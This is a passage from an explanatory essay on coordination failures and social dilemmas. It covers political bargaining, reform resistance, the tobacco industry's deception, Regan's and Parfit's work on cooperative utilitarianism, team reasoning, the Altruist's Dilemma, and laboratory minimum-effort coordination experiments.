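The households could also try to buy the producers out. The households together lose $200 million a year and the producers gain $100 million, so a payment of $150 million a year would leave both sides better off. Economists associate this reasoning with Ronald Coase, who argued that people who can bargain freely and enforce their bargains will reach an efficient result, whoever has the legal rights at the start.

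In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Daron Acemoglu argues that politics doesn't work this way because nobody can enforce a bargain against whoever controls the state. Suppose a ruling family takes 30 a year from an economy that produces 100. Under fairer laws the economy would produce 150. The citizens could pay the family 40 a year to give up power and still keep 110, where they now keep 70. But once the family has given up power, the citizens can stop paying. If the family instead keeps power and promises to respect the new laws, the citizens have good reason to doubt the promise, because the family could still seize whatever they build. So the family stays in power, and the economy keeps producing 100 because the citizens don't invest.

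Both sides would accept the reform and the payment together if someone could guarantee them. That guarantee is hard to provide because it would have to come from the powerful themselves or whoever replaces them.

### When people don't know whether they will win

A reform can also fail when most people would gain from it, even if nobody is especially powerful. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed how in *Resistance to Reform* (1991). Suppose a country has 100 workers, and a trade reform would help one industry and hurt another. The 40 workers in the first industry would each gain 0.2. Of the 60 in the second, 20 would move to the first industry and also gain 0.2 each, while the other 40 would each lose 0.2. Nobody knows in advance which 20 will move.

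| Workers | Result of the reform | Vote before it | Vote after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 already in the growing industry | +0.2 each | For | Keep it |
| 20 who will move there | +0.2 each | Against | Keep it |
| 40 who will stay behind | –0.2 each | Against | Repeal it |

Each of the 60 has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2. The average result is a loss of about 0.07, so all 60 vote no and the reform fails 60 to 40. They vote no even if they understand the odds and care only about the average result. If a government imposed the reform anyway, 60 workers, including 20 who had voted no, would end up better off and would vote to keep it. Fernandez and Rodrik noted that authoritarian governments had imposed trade reforms in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey against the wishes of businesses that later defended them.

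Compensation could in principle solve the problem. If each of the 60 winners paid 0.16 and each of the 40 losers received 0.24, all 100 workers would end up 0.04 better off. But after the reform the winners are a majority and can vote to stop paying, so Acemoglu's difficulty arises here too.

The guarantee test therefore has to specify what someone is guaranteeing. The 60 workers would support the reform if they were promised that each of them would gain, but not if they were promised only that it would go ahead.

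### The tobacco industry

In December 1953, after researchers had produced tumours in mice with cigarette tar, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a joint response. The next month they published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers, promising to pay for research and to put people's health above every other consideration.

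Tobacco companies were more candid in private. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer wrote that nicotine was addictive, and a 1969 company document described its strategy as "Doubt is our product". Yet in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

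Competition can explain a little of this, because a company that admitted the danger on its own might have lost customers to rivals that kept quiet. But the companies coordinated very well. They met, agreed on a policy and stuck to it for about forty years. They would also have rejected a guarantee that all of them would be honest, because the whole industry would have lost customers.

Cigarette advertising looks much more like the fish farms than the rest of the business does. It partly just moved smokers from one brand to another, so each company had to advertise because the others did. In 1969 the companies offered to jointly stop advertising on television and radio, and Congress soon banned those advertisements. The companies also had another motive, since the ban ended the free airtime that broadcasters had been giving to anti-smoking messages.

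The no-villain account misses two things about the deception. First, it takes what people know as given, but the companies spent decades shaping what smokers knew. A smoker can't say whether he would prefer the alternative if somebody is hiding what smoking will do to him. Second, the account suggests that better people in the same jobs would have done much the same. They would have faced the same pressure to sell cigarettes, but it would not have forced them to lie under oath. Smokers needed honest information and courts that could punish the people who had kept it from them, and trust among the companies would not have been a remedy.

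### Are people as selfish as the account assumes?

The tobacco executives behaved worse than the no-villain account requires, but José Luis Ricón argues on his blog Nintil that most people behave better than that. He agrees that incentives cause many of the world's problems, but thinks Alexander is pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100 percent selfish. Ricón suggests that much of this pessimism would go away if we assumed they were 95 percent selfish instead.

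Ricón applies this to Alexander's country of compulsory electric shocks. Somebody tells their family over dinner that the system is absurd. The rules require the family to kill the speaker, but people don't kill their relatives over a remark. They find that they all agree, each talks to a few friends, and the system slowly collapses. This is a good reply, because people can solve an assurance problem by learning what the others really think. He accepts that it would be harder in a place like North Korea, where the state controls information.

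The fish farms are a harder case for him. If "95 percent selfish" means that a farmer values a dollar of his neighbours' money at five cents of his own, the farmer counts the $999 a month that his waste costs them as about $50. He gains $299 by disconnecting his filter, so he still disconnects it. He would keep it on only if he valued their dollar at about 30 cents. Valuing other people's money at five cents on the dollar is enough to stop someone from harming them only when the harm is at least 20 times his gain.

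Ricón's other argument is that true prisoner's dilemmas are rare, because people usually deal with one another again and can punish cheating. Experiments find more cooperation than pure selfishness predicts, and some communities have looked after shared land and water for generations. But repetition helps only if people can tell who cheated. In one example of a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 4 for a lone defector, with a 60 percent chance of another round each time. By Dasdan's formula, the threat of permanent retaliation keeps both players cooperating only if each defection has at least a one-in-three chance of being caught. Farmers who share a lake could go on polluting it for years if they can't trace the waste to its source.

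Ricón also doubts that competition is usually as fierce as Alexander describes. For example, PayPal and its rival X.com merged in 2000 when both feared that a financial crash would ruin them. Companies can also see trouble coming and copy one another's solutions, which Alexander's rats can't do. These points weaken the claim that competition must eventually remove everyone who holds on to other values, at least in industries where firms have some profit to spare.

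Ricón's most useful objection concerns sweatshops. Alexander suggests that owners may want to pay more but can't do so alone. Ricón replies that the owners don't seem to care very much about their workers, in which case low pay reflects what the owners want. He adds that sweatshops often pay more than the other jobs available. Under the guarantee test, the disagreement about owners becomes a factual question of whether they would support a higher minimum wage that also bound all their competitors. Some might and others wouldn't, so the same industry can contain both a coordination failure and a distributive conflict.

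### Responsibility when nobody is to blame

Sweatshops also raise the question of who should address a harm that many people helped to produce. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young used them as a main example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006). Shoppers, retailers, factory owners and governments all help sustain garment workers' living conditions, though most of them break no law and mean no harm.

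Young's book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) begins with a single mother called Sandy, whose landlord is selling her building to a developer. Flats near her job cost too much, a flat further out means buying a car, and the car uses up the money she needs for a deposit, so she and her two children face homelessness. Young calls this structural injustice, because Sandy's position exposes her to a serious harm that no particular person caused by acting wrongly.

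Young distinguishes two models of responsibility. Under the liability model, we look for the person whose wrongful act caused the harm and blame, punish or charge them. She keeps this model for cases that fit it, and the tobacco companies clearly do. Under her social connection model, people are responsible for an injustice because their ordinary actions help to produce it. They need not feel guilty, but they must work with others to change the arrangement. How much each should do depends on their power to change it, how much they benefit from it, how strong their interest in changing it is, and whether they already belong to a group that could act. Young includes the victims among those responsible, since they have the strongest interest in change and often know most about the problem.

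In her foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to Young's reluctance to blame people for the past. She argued that if you have a responsibility to act today and do nothing, other people can fairly blame you tomorrow. This seems right, at least for people who knew about the injustice and could have helped without much sacrifice.

This kind of responsibility is also hard to meet in practice because, according to Young, people can do so only by acting together. A shopper who accepts her argument can therefore still leave the organising to somebody else, much as one of Olson's households can.

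## Which failures does a shared goal remove, and which remain?

A shopper may leave the organising to somebody else because she would rather keep her evenings free. Suppose instead that she, the factory owners and everybody else wanted only the greatest total wellbeing. This shared goal would end social dilemmas and distributive conflicts, but not assurance problems. It can even create assurance problems among people who would have had none if they had been selfish.

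### How much people have to care

Many social dilemmas are about paying for a public good, which benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped pay for it. In the usual model, each of *n* people can give money to a common fund, and every dollar in the fund pays *m* dollars to each member, including the giver. When *m* is below 1 but *nm* is above 1, each dollar given returns less than a dollar to the giver but more than a dollar to the group as a whole.

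With four people and *m* at 0.4, each dollar put in the fund returns 40 cents to the giver and $1.60 to the group. If each person starts with $10 and gives it all, each ends up with $16. But whatever the others do, a person gains 60 cents by keeping a dollar instead of giving it, so if all four are selfish, they give nothing and each stays at $10.

Now suppose a person values a dollar in someone else's hands at *w* dollars of their own. Giving a dollar costs them 1 − *m*. It brings *m* to each of the other *n* − 1 people, and the giver values that at *w*(*n* − 1)*m*. They will give if the benefit is larger than the cost, which happens when

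*w* > (1 − *m*) / ((*n* − 1)*m*).

For the group of four, the threshold is 0.6 divided by 1.2, or 0.5, so people who value a neighbour's dollar at more than 50 cents will give everything. At *w* = 1, where people count everyone equally, the condition reduces to *nm* > 1, which was already true, so the dilemma disappears. The fish farmers' threshold of about 30 cents comes from the same comparison of cost and benefit.

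In the model, each dollar does the same amount of good no matter how many are already in the fund, so the formula doesn't include what other people give. Someone above the threshold will contribute even if nobody else does, so they don't need to trust the others or get promises from them.

Whether a larger group makes cooperation easier depends on the good. If each of 100 people gets 40 cents from every dollar contributed, as they might with a lighthouse, the threshold falls to about 1.5 cents, and even Ricón's 95 percent selfish people would contribute. But if the $1.60 is divided among the 100, the threshold rises to about 62 cents.

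A strong enough concern for others also settles distributive conflicts. Astrid, the engineer who earns $1,000 more under Java, would switch to C++ if she valued a dollar for Bettina at more than a third of a dollar for herself, because the switch gains Bettina $3,000. A landlord who cared about her tenant's wellbeing as much as her own would cut the rent whenever the money did more for the tenant than for her.

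The motive can do some good even if not everyone has it. If 900 of the thousand fish farmers have it, they keep their filters on and still earn $600 a month each, while the other 100 earn $900. But if more than 700 farmers lack it, the rest go bankrupt. A goal that only some competitors share can therefore change the incentives those competitors respond to without protecting them from selection.

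### Why a common aim removes the dilemma

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a general reason for this result in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called a theory of how to live directly collectively self-defeating if it is "certain" that when everyone successfully follows it, each person achieves the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it (quoted in Adams 1989, *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*). Selfishness is self-defeating in this sense in a prisoner's dilemma, because when both players successfully pursue their own interests, each gets 1 instead of 3.

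That can happen only if the players have different aims. Consequentialism holds that the one ultimate moral aim is for outcomes to be as good as possible, so it gives everyone the same aim. If two people make the outcome better by that measure, neither can have lost by it.

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), the philosopher Donald Regan proved that people with a common aim cannot face a prisoner's dilemma. If they did, each person would have an act that served the aim at least as well as any other, whatever the rest did, yet the outcome would be worse if everyone chose that act than if they followed some other pattern. But if people started from the better pattern and switched to their supposedly best acts one at a time, no switch could make the outcome worse. The final outcome would therefore be at least as good as the first, which contradicts the assumption that it was worse.

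The prisoner's dilemma shows where the proof breaks down for selfish players. With payoffs of 3, 4, 0 and 1, the players get a total of 6 when both cooperate. The total drops to 4 when one defects and to 2 when the other defects too. Each time, the player who defects gains 1 and the other loses 3. Players who cared about the total would not defect in either case.

Regan's example of Charlotte and Emily, who can each cross a lawn or walk round it, shows how their common aim restrains them. The untouched grass is worth 10 units, and each crossing saves time worth 4. The first crossing does 3 units of damage, and a second destroys the remaining 7. The total is therefore 10 if neither crosses, 11 if one does and 8 if both do. If Charlotte is already crossing, Emily would gain 4 by crossing too but destroy 7, so she should walk round.

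Regan argued that at least one crossing must make a difference, because otherwise all the crossings together couldn't ruin the lawn. He was replying to the argument that a well-meaning person would cross anyway, since one more person never makes any difference.

The same mistake can defeat a shared goal when each person's effect is tiny. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) imagined a city like Los Angeles in which many drivers fail to repair the purifiers on their exhausts. No driver makes anyone's air noticeably worse, but together they cause a lot of suffering. A driver who wants everyone to be well but ignores effects too small to notice will go on polluting. In the formula, he has the right *w* but has rounded *m* down to zero. People who share a goal also need to agree on how to achieve it, which is hard when the relevant knowledge is scattered among many of them.

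### Wanting the same result and still missing it

Charlotte and Emily can still choose wrongly if they choose at the same time, because each needs to know what the other is doing. Regan's main example isolates this difficulty. Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. The table gives the value of each outcome.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
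|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

Each cell holds one number because Whiff and Poof want exactly the same thing. Both would like to end up with 10. If neither pushes, the result is 6, and if only one pushes, it is 0. So when neither pushes, each has done the best they could given what the other did, but they still end up with 4 units less than if both had pushed. They face an assurance problem even though neither has any private interests.

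Regan stated his results in terms of act-utilitarianism, the view that each person should do whichever act has the best consequences in the circumstances, including what other people do. He proved that if a group produces the best outcome it can, every member must have acted as act-utilitarianism requires, because otherwise someone could have produced a better outcome by acting differently. But everyone can act as it requires and the group can still miss the best outcome, as the case of Whiff and Poof shows.

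This is consistent with Parfit's argument that, when people share an aim, success by each person isn't certain to make things worse. Regan asked a different question, whether success by each person is certain to produce the best result, and it isn't. Regan deliberately left open which consequences are good, so the problem applies to any goal that people try to advance one act at a time, not only to wellbeing.

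Regan discussed a larger version of the problem, originally from Gerald Barnes, in which a dictator rules 1,000 people. An uprising of 500 would succeed, but the dictator would execute everyone in a smaller one, and his police catch anyone who tries to organise. If nobody rises up, each citizen has done the best they could on their own.

Jan Narveson, another philosopher, suggested that somebody should start things off by running through the streets with a gun. Whether this would work depends on what the others believe. If all 1,000 citizens want the best for everyone, but each believes that the other 999 are selfish and frightened, nobody will follow the person with the gun, because the citizens don't know that they share a goal.

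In some problems of this kind, trying does no harm. Parfit compared the possible outcomes to a landscape in which higher ground is better. Sometimes a group is in a flat valley, where one person who aims for the best outcome alone changes nothing, so everybody might as well try. When neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, they are on a lower peak, where anyone who sets off alone makes the outcome worse. Parfit noted that many apparent valleys are really low peaks, because trying usually uses up something, such as the time it takes to cast an extra vote for a candidate who is certain to lose.

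### Isn't the answer obvious?

Most readers will feel that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push, and Regan agreed. But he argued that this doesn't follow from their shared aim alone, and he examined several attempts to show that it does.

One is to assume that the other person is equally likely to push or not. Pushing is then worth 5 to Whiff on average, and not pushing is worth 3. Poof can reason the same way, so both push. Whiff should push if he thinks there is more than a 37.5 percent chance that Poof will.

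But this success depends on the numbers in the table. Regan changed one of them, making the result 5 if Whiff alone pushed. Whiff would still push, because pushing is now worth 7.5 on average and not pushing is worth 3. Poof wouldn't push, because Poof's average is 5 for pushing and 5.5 for not pushing. They would end up with 5, which is worse than either equilibrium.

Another attempt gives everyone who takes part in a joint achievement an equal share of the credit. Regan tested this with an example of 100 people, at least 60 of whom must take part to produce a benefit. Anyone who stays out can do 1 unit of good elsewhere. If the benefit is 110 units and 99 people are already taking part, the hundredth would earn 1.1 units of credit by joining, so she joins although she isn't needed. If the benefit is 50 units and 59 people are taking part, the sixtieth would earn only about 0.83, so she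 stays out and the group loses all 50. Counting only the difference your own act makes avoids both mistakes, but it doesn't solve Whiff and Poof's problem.

The most natural objection is that Whiff and Poof should just talk to each other. Regan answered that people often can't, and that when they can, the effort of arranging an agreement may outweigh the gain. He also argued that even an agreement to push might not solve the problem, because both might break it. The result would then be 6, and since either of them would have made it 0 by keeping his word, each would again have done the best act open to him given what the other did.

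The agreement usually gives each of them a reason to expect the other to push, but Regan argued that this reason comes from something besides the shared aim. People expect others to keep agreements if they live among people who generally do. In a society where everyone ignored promises, keeping one would do little to start a general practice, so breaking it could still be the best individual act.

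The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave a more everyday example: he is about to bump into someone on the pavement and calls out to them to go to their left. He thought the other person would naturally obey, since both want to avoid a collision. Regan replied that they would obey only because they already lived in a world where people use speech to communicate, and that otherwise the shout could be just a noise.

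Regan's reply is correct, but it concedes a lot. Real people have languages and a habit of keeping promises, and he explicitly allowed that act-utilitarians could use agreements. A shared aim should also make talk more reliable than in a social dilemma, because neither person gains by lying about what he will do. So communication will often be enough for two people with buttons to coordinate, but it is less likely to be enough for 1,000 people under a dictator, because they can't talk safely and need to know a great deal about one another.

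### Why no rule about acts can guarantee the best result

If Whiff and Poof both follow the rule "do your part in whatever pattern would be best if everyone did theirs" instead of act-utilitarianism, both push and they produce 10 every time. But if only Whiff follows it and Poof doesn't push, Whiff still pushes and they produce 0.

Regan therefore looked for a theory that works however many people follow it. He called a theory adaptable if those who follow it, whether one person or everybody, always produce the best result they can together, given what everyone else does. He then proved that no theory can be adaptable if it only specifies acts, such as pushing or not pushing. The proof needs nothing beyond the original table:

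1. Suppose there is an adaptable theory that looks only at acts, and suppose Poof doesn't push.
2. If Whiff is the only one following the theory, he must produce the best result he can alone. So following it must mean not pushing.
3. The theory looks only at what people do, so this can't depend on why Poof didn't push. Whiff follows the theory by not pushing, whether Poof is following it or not.
4. The same holds for Poof when Whiff doesn't push.
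5. So if neither pushes, both are following the theory. They get 6 when they could have had 10, and the theory isn't adaptable after all.

The proof relies on the fact that a theory about acts can't distinguish a Poof who refuses to cooperate from a Poof who would gladly have pushed. Whiff should respond differently to each, but in both cases Poof doesn't push the button.

Regan's remedy, which he called co-operative utilitarianism, adds requirements about how people decide. Each person should:

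1. be ready to take part in a joint effort to produce the best result;
2. work out who else is ready and understands the situation;
3. find out what everyone else is doing or would do;
4. identify the best plan for the group of cooperators, given the behaviour of the rest;
5. do their own part in that plan.

If Poof is selfish, Whiff has nobody to cooperate with, so the best Whiff can do is not push. If both are following the procedure, each recognises that the other is, and both push. If neither pushes, at least one of them can't have followed the procedure correctly, which is why the theorem doesn't apply to this remedy.

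People can also produce the right result without cooperating. In one of Regan's examples, Whiff and Poof are both purely selfish, and both push because they misunderstand their own interests. They get the right result, worth 10, by luck. To cooperate, they would have to be trying to reach a result they both value, and have some correct beliefs about each other's intentions and no false beliefs about what the other thinks.

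The second step is the weak one because it is circular. To decide whether Poof is available, Whiff has to know whether Poof counts Whiff as available, and Poof has to know the same about Whiff. Regan spent two chapters and an appendix on this problem. Parfit called the theory extremely complicated and said Regan himself admitted that it partly fails, because it can't wholly explain how people manage to cooperate.

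Parfit thought that one extra sentence could replace the theory. We can ask whether each person acted rightly, and separately whether they acted rightly together. If neither pushes, each acted rightly but together they acted wrongly. Parfit compared this to a group that is strong although each of its members is weak.

That sentence describes the failure, but Whiff can't use it to decide what to do. Parfit answered that people have to decide by what they have reason to believe, and that the problem is easy when they do. The best outcome stands out, so each can predict that the other will aim for it, and should then aim for it too. Thomas Schelling had explained how people coordinate without talking, by picking whatever seems the natural choice to both. Parfit added that selfish people could coordinate just as well, since their interests coincide here.

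The option that stands out may not be the best one, as Parfit's rescue example shows. Two rescuers each choose between three plans, and they save nobody unless they choose the same one. They save nine people if both choose A, and ten if both choose B or both choose C. Plan A stands out because it is the only plan that saves nine. If the rescuers picked at random between B and C, they would match half the time and save five people on average, so they are right to choose A.

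Parfit granted that such reasoning will sometimes fail, such as when nothing stands out or when some credible joker has told each person that the other will choose badly, but he thought no other theory would do better overall. Not everyone accepted that act-utilitarians could reason their way out. *Act utilitarianism and dynamic deliberation* (1994) examines a method in which people repeatedly revise their expectations as they deliberate, and concludes that it is still not enough in some coordination problems.

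Regan and Parfit were partly answering different questions. Regan showed that a shared goal doesn't guarantee coordination, and Parfit showed that two sensible people will usually coordinate anyway. For a society, it matters more how well Parfit's method works when a good outcome depends on thousands of people, each guessing what the others will find obvious.

### When caring makes things worse

In Regan's case the bad equilibrium is there from the start. The economist Kenneth Corts showed in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006), published in the Cambridge journal *Economics and Philosophy*, that altruism can also create one. To see how, suppose two students are deciding whether to study for an exam:

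| | The other studies | The other doesn't study |
|---|---|---|
| **You study** | 2, 2 | 2, −4 |
| **You don't study** | −4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Selfish students have no difficulty. Each gets 2 by studying, whatever the other does, and either −4 or 0 by not studying, so both study.

Now suppose that both students care only about their combined payoff, which is 4 if both study, 0 if neither does and −2 if only one does. If you expect the other student not to study, you won't study either, because you would gain 2 but they would lose 4. It is now an equilibrium for neither to study, so caring about the total has turned an easy decision into an assurance problem.

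The bad equilibrium appears even when the students are only partly altruistic, provided each values the other's payoff more than half as much as their own. But it is fairly easy to avoid. Fully altruistic students will both study if each thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that the other will, so only rather pessimistic altruists end up worse off than selfish students.

Corts also showed that people who care somewhat about others, but more about themselves, can end up with lower total welfare than selfish people would. This result doesn't depend on pessimism, and it can occur even without a coordination problem. For example, suppose Ann supplies Ben's shop and can guarantee his bank loans, while Ben can run the shop carefully or gamble with it. Ann's payoff is listed first.

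| | Ben is careful | Ben gambles |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann doesn't guarantee** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann guarantees** | 3, 7 | −4, 11 |

If both are selfish, Ann never offers the guarantee and Ben is careful, for a total of 8.

If each values the other's payoff at half their own, Ann offers Ben the guarantee whatever she expects him to do. When he is careful, it lowers her payoff by 1 and raises his by 3, which she counts as 1.5. When he gambles, it lowers hers by 4 and raises his by 11, which she counts as 5.5. Once Ben has the guarantee, gambling raises his payoff by 4 and lowers Ann's by 7, which he counts as only 3.5, so he gambles and their payoffs total 7.

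If they count each other equally, Ann still offers the guarantee, but Ben is now careful. The total is 10.

Each of the three cases has only one equilibrium, so nobody has misjudged what anyone else will do. Ann cares enough to make herself vulnerable to Ben, but Ben doesn't care enough to justify her trust. In this example, total wellbeing falls below 8 for any shared weight between about 0.37 and 0.57. A campaign that made people somewhat more concerned for one another would therefore not reliably raise total wellbeing, even though complete success would raise it here.

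These results show that a step towards a shared goal can make outcomes worse. They don't show how often altruism has this effect, and in the public goods model it never does.

### Asking what "we" should do

Whiff and Poof each ask, "What should I do, given what the other will do?" The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed a theory called team reasoning, in which people instead ask, "What should we do?" A team reasoner looks for the combination of choices that would be best for the group and does their own part in it. For Whiff and Poof, the best combination is for both to push, so each pushes.

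*Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) formalises this with a team utility function that gives a number to every combination of choices. A team reasoning equilibrium is a combination that maximises this function. If the function rises whenever members become better off, every such equilibrium is Pareto efficient.

In a social dilemma, team reasoners who care about the total payoff will cooperate, but so will ordinary altruists. Team reasoning explains more than altruism does when people already agree on how to rank the outcomes. It also fits intuition, since most people choose the better option in laboratory versions of the Whiff and Poof game, and many would say they did so because it was obviously best for both players.

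A team reasoner may meet somebody who isn't one. Bacharach allowed for this by supposing that each person reasons as a team member only with some probability, and asking which instructions would then be best for the team. Suppose Whiff and Poof each follow the team's instructions with probability *p* and otherwise don't push. Instructions to push give an average result of 10*p*² + 6(1 − *p*)², while instructions not to push always give 6. Pushing is the better plan only when *p* is above three quarters, so a team with less reliable members would do better to settle for 6.

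The philosopher Max Khan Hayward (2024), in *Doing our 'best'?*, argued that this difficulty affects real altruists, in what he calls the Altruist's Dilemma. A graduate named Henry wants to do as much good as he can and considers working for political reform. An advisory organisation points out that a reform needs many supporters and probably won't get them, so he would do more good by earning money to give to effective charities. This seems right to him until he realises that the organisation is giving all his talented friends the same advice. If they had all gone into politics, the reform would probably have succeeded, and Hayward stipulates that this would have been better than all their donations.

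The coin-toss method that helps Whiff and Poof makes things worse for Henry. Suppose a reform worth 1,000 units needs the work of 80 out of 100 graduates, and each graduate could instead do 1 unit of good through charity. The best plan yields 1,020 units, with 80 graduates campaigning and 20 donating. If Henry treats each of the other 99 as a coin toss, his joining makes a difference only if exactly 79 of them join, which has a less than one in a billion chance. He therefore gives to charity, and if all the graduates reason this way, they produce only 100 units.

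Brian Berkey, a philosopher who has defended effective altruism against similar criticism, replied that its principles already recommend political change if that would do the most good. Hayward thinks this reply is circular, because whether political change would do the most good depends on how many altruists choose to pursue it, which depends on what their principles recommend.

But team reasoning doesn't solve Henry's problem either. If too few of his friends reason as a team, he wastes his effort on a campaign that can't succeed. He now has to guess how they will reason as well as what they will do, which is the same sort of problem one level up. Hayward concludes that people have moral reasons both to do their part in the best collective plan and to do the best they can given what others are likely to do, and that neither kind of reason always overrides the other.

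The two agree when people can count on one another. If Henry can predict that enough of his friends will campaign, and that the campaign needs him, joining is both his part in the best plan and the best thing he can do on his own. Hayward therefore thinks that even altruists need social norms and organisations to establish when everyone should cooperate by default. He also suggests a habit of solidarity, as in the trade union movement, and penalties for people who don't cooperate.

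Someone who leaves a campaign because a charity needs the money can weaken it as much as someone who leaves out of laziness, so there may be a case for penalising even people who are trying to do good. Hayward's *Utility Cascades* describes how altruists who keep revising their estimates of a project's effectiveness can push the outcome further and further from the best one. For instance, a few supporters may leave a campaign that looks weak, which makes it weaker and gives others a reason to leave.

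Hayward's story depends on assuming that the reform would be worth more than the donations. Real altruists would have to establish this case by case. Philosophers also dispute how general the problem is. Larry Temkin has argued that people who each do the most good they can may together produce a worse outcome. *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism* replies that his argument relies on controversial views about impartiality and about what makes outcomes good.

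*Doing Wrong with Others* (Baum 2025) is the most detailed recent reply to Regan. It begins with Germany in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine threatened the gas supply. The economy minister told households that every kilowatt hour they saved would help, but critics said private savings were too small to matter. Baum asks whether people who each do what is right are guaranteed to bring about the best result they could together. He argues that a more developed form of act-consequentialism can guarantee this in a broad class of cases, contrary to what most philosophers have thought. It can't do so in another important class, but Baum doesn't think this is a reason to abandon the theory.

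## What happens when groups with a common interest are tested?

Regan argued that people can want the same result and still miss it. The economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil described a close laboratory counterpart in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). In each round, every student in a group of 14 to 16 at Texas A&M University chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort anyone chose, minus 10 cents times their own effort.

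If everyone chooses 7, each earns $1.30, the most anybody can get. If everyone chooses 1, each earns 70 cents. A student who drops to 6 while the others choose 7 saves 10 cents of effort but loses 20 cents in earnings, so cheating loses money. But effort above the group's lowest is wasted, so the best choice is always to match the lowest effort among the others. Any number is therefore an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. This is an assurance problem with seven levels instead of two, and economists call it the minimum-effort or weakest-link game.

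Effort collapsed in the large groups. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, reports that 72 percent of the students had reached an effort of 1 within ten rounds. In all seven groups, somebody chose 1 in every round after the third. Pairs that stayed together did much better, and 12 of 14 reached an effort of 7. When the experimenters reshuffled the pairs every round, effort varied with no clear trend.

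The students in the large groups understood the game. When the experimenters stopped charging for effort, 84 percent chose 7 immediately and 96 percent did so by the fifth round. Despite their recent success, 84 percent were choosing 1 within five rounds of the charge being restored.

### Why one doubter is enough

Suppose you are choosing between 7 and 1, and you expect everyone else to choose one of those numbers too. Choosing 7 earns you 60 cents more than choosing 1 if everybody else also chooses 7, and 60 cents less if anybody doesn't, so you need better than even odds that they all will. With one partner, you need to be just over 50 percent sure that person will choose 7. In a group of 15, if the others decide independently, you need to be about 95 percent sure of each of them. If you are only 90 percent sure of each, the chance that all 14 choose 7 is 23 percent, and choosing 7 earns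 you about 37 cents on average, compared with a certain 70 cents for choosing 1.

You may also trust everyone's intentions but suspect that somebody else in the group doesn't. That person would sensibly choose low effort, which makes low effort sensible for you too. Once the lowest effort has fallen, one person can't raise it unless they are the only one who chose it.

*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects the results of several experiments with this game. The table gives the lowest effort in each group's fifth round.

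| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The experimenters paid each student for their own result, so the students had a common interest but not necessarily a shared motive. If all 15 members of a group cared only about the group's total earnings, choosing 7 instead of 1 would still cost 60 cents, but it would bring the group $18 if everyone else had also chosen 7. Choosing 7 would then be worthwhile if there were more than a one-in-30 chance that all the others would too, which means being about 78 percent sure of each instead of 95 percent. But everyone choosing 1 would still be an equilibrium, and after ten rounds of failure the members would have little reason to be that confident in each other.

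One doubter has this much power only because pay depends on the lowest effort. Van Huyck and his colleagues also paid groups of nine according to the median effort, the middle one when all nine are ranked. With minor exceptions, these groups settled at their first-round median and stayed there instead of collapsing. Some real problems may be closer to this version. For example, an uprising that needs 500 of 1,000 citizens can survive a few hundred doubters. A dike around an island is closer to the lowest-effort version, because it fails at its lowest point.

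### Starting small

Large firms and communities do coordinate, which is puzzling if large groups in laboratories can't. Weber's explanation is that few of them started large. He tested this with groups of 12 students, who played the same game with every payment 40 cents lower. The five groups that started with 12 members all fell to 1.

In nine other sessions, two students played the first several rounds while the other ten watched. Weber then added the rest, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule that everybody knew. When the groups reached 12 members, the lowest effort was still 7 in three of them, and it was 5 in a fourth and 3 in a fifth. In the other four, it had fallen to 1 by the fourth round at full size.

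The newcomers' knowledge of the group's record seems to have made the difference. In three further sessions, they waited in another room and learned nothing about earlier rounds, and all three groups were at 1 by the time they had eight members. Three sessions is a small sample, but in each, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 on their first turn, so the failures weren't due to one unusual student.

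Groups can also learn the wrong lesson from their history. In one session, the lowest effort fell by one when somebody joined, and members who came to expect the drop lowered their own effort in advance. In a related experiment, Weber let four students decide how fast their groups should grow. All four expanded their groups too fast. Two started again more slowly, and their groups reached 12 members with lowest efforts of 6 and 7.

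As Weber acknowledges, this doesn't help a group that is already large and stuck.

### Bonuses and messages

Jordi Brandts and David Cooper studied groups that were already stuck at low effort. They set up "firms" of four students, each of whom chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours a week. Everyone received a bonus that depended on the lowest number of hours anyone in their firm chose. For the first ten rounds, Brandts and Cooper set the bonus so low that most firms fell to zero hours. Then they raised it.

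Brandts (2009), in *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations*, explains how sure employees had to be of one another for working more hours to be worthwhile. Going from 0 to 10 hours costs an employee 50 units of the experiment's currency. At the low bonus of 6 per hour, it brings in 60 if the other three do the same, so an employee has to be about 94 percent sure that each of them will. At a bonus of 14, it brings in 140, and 71 percent is enough.

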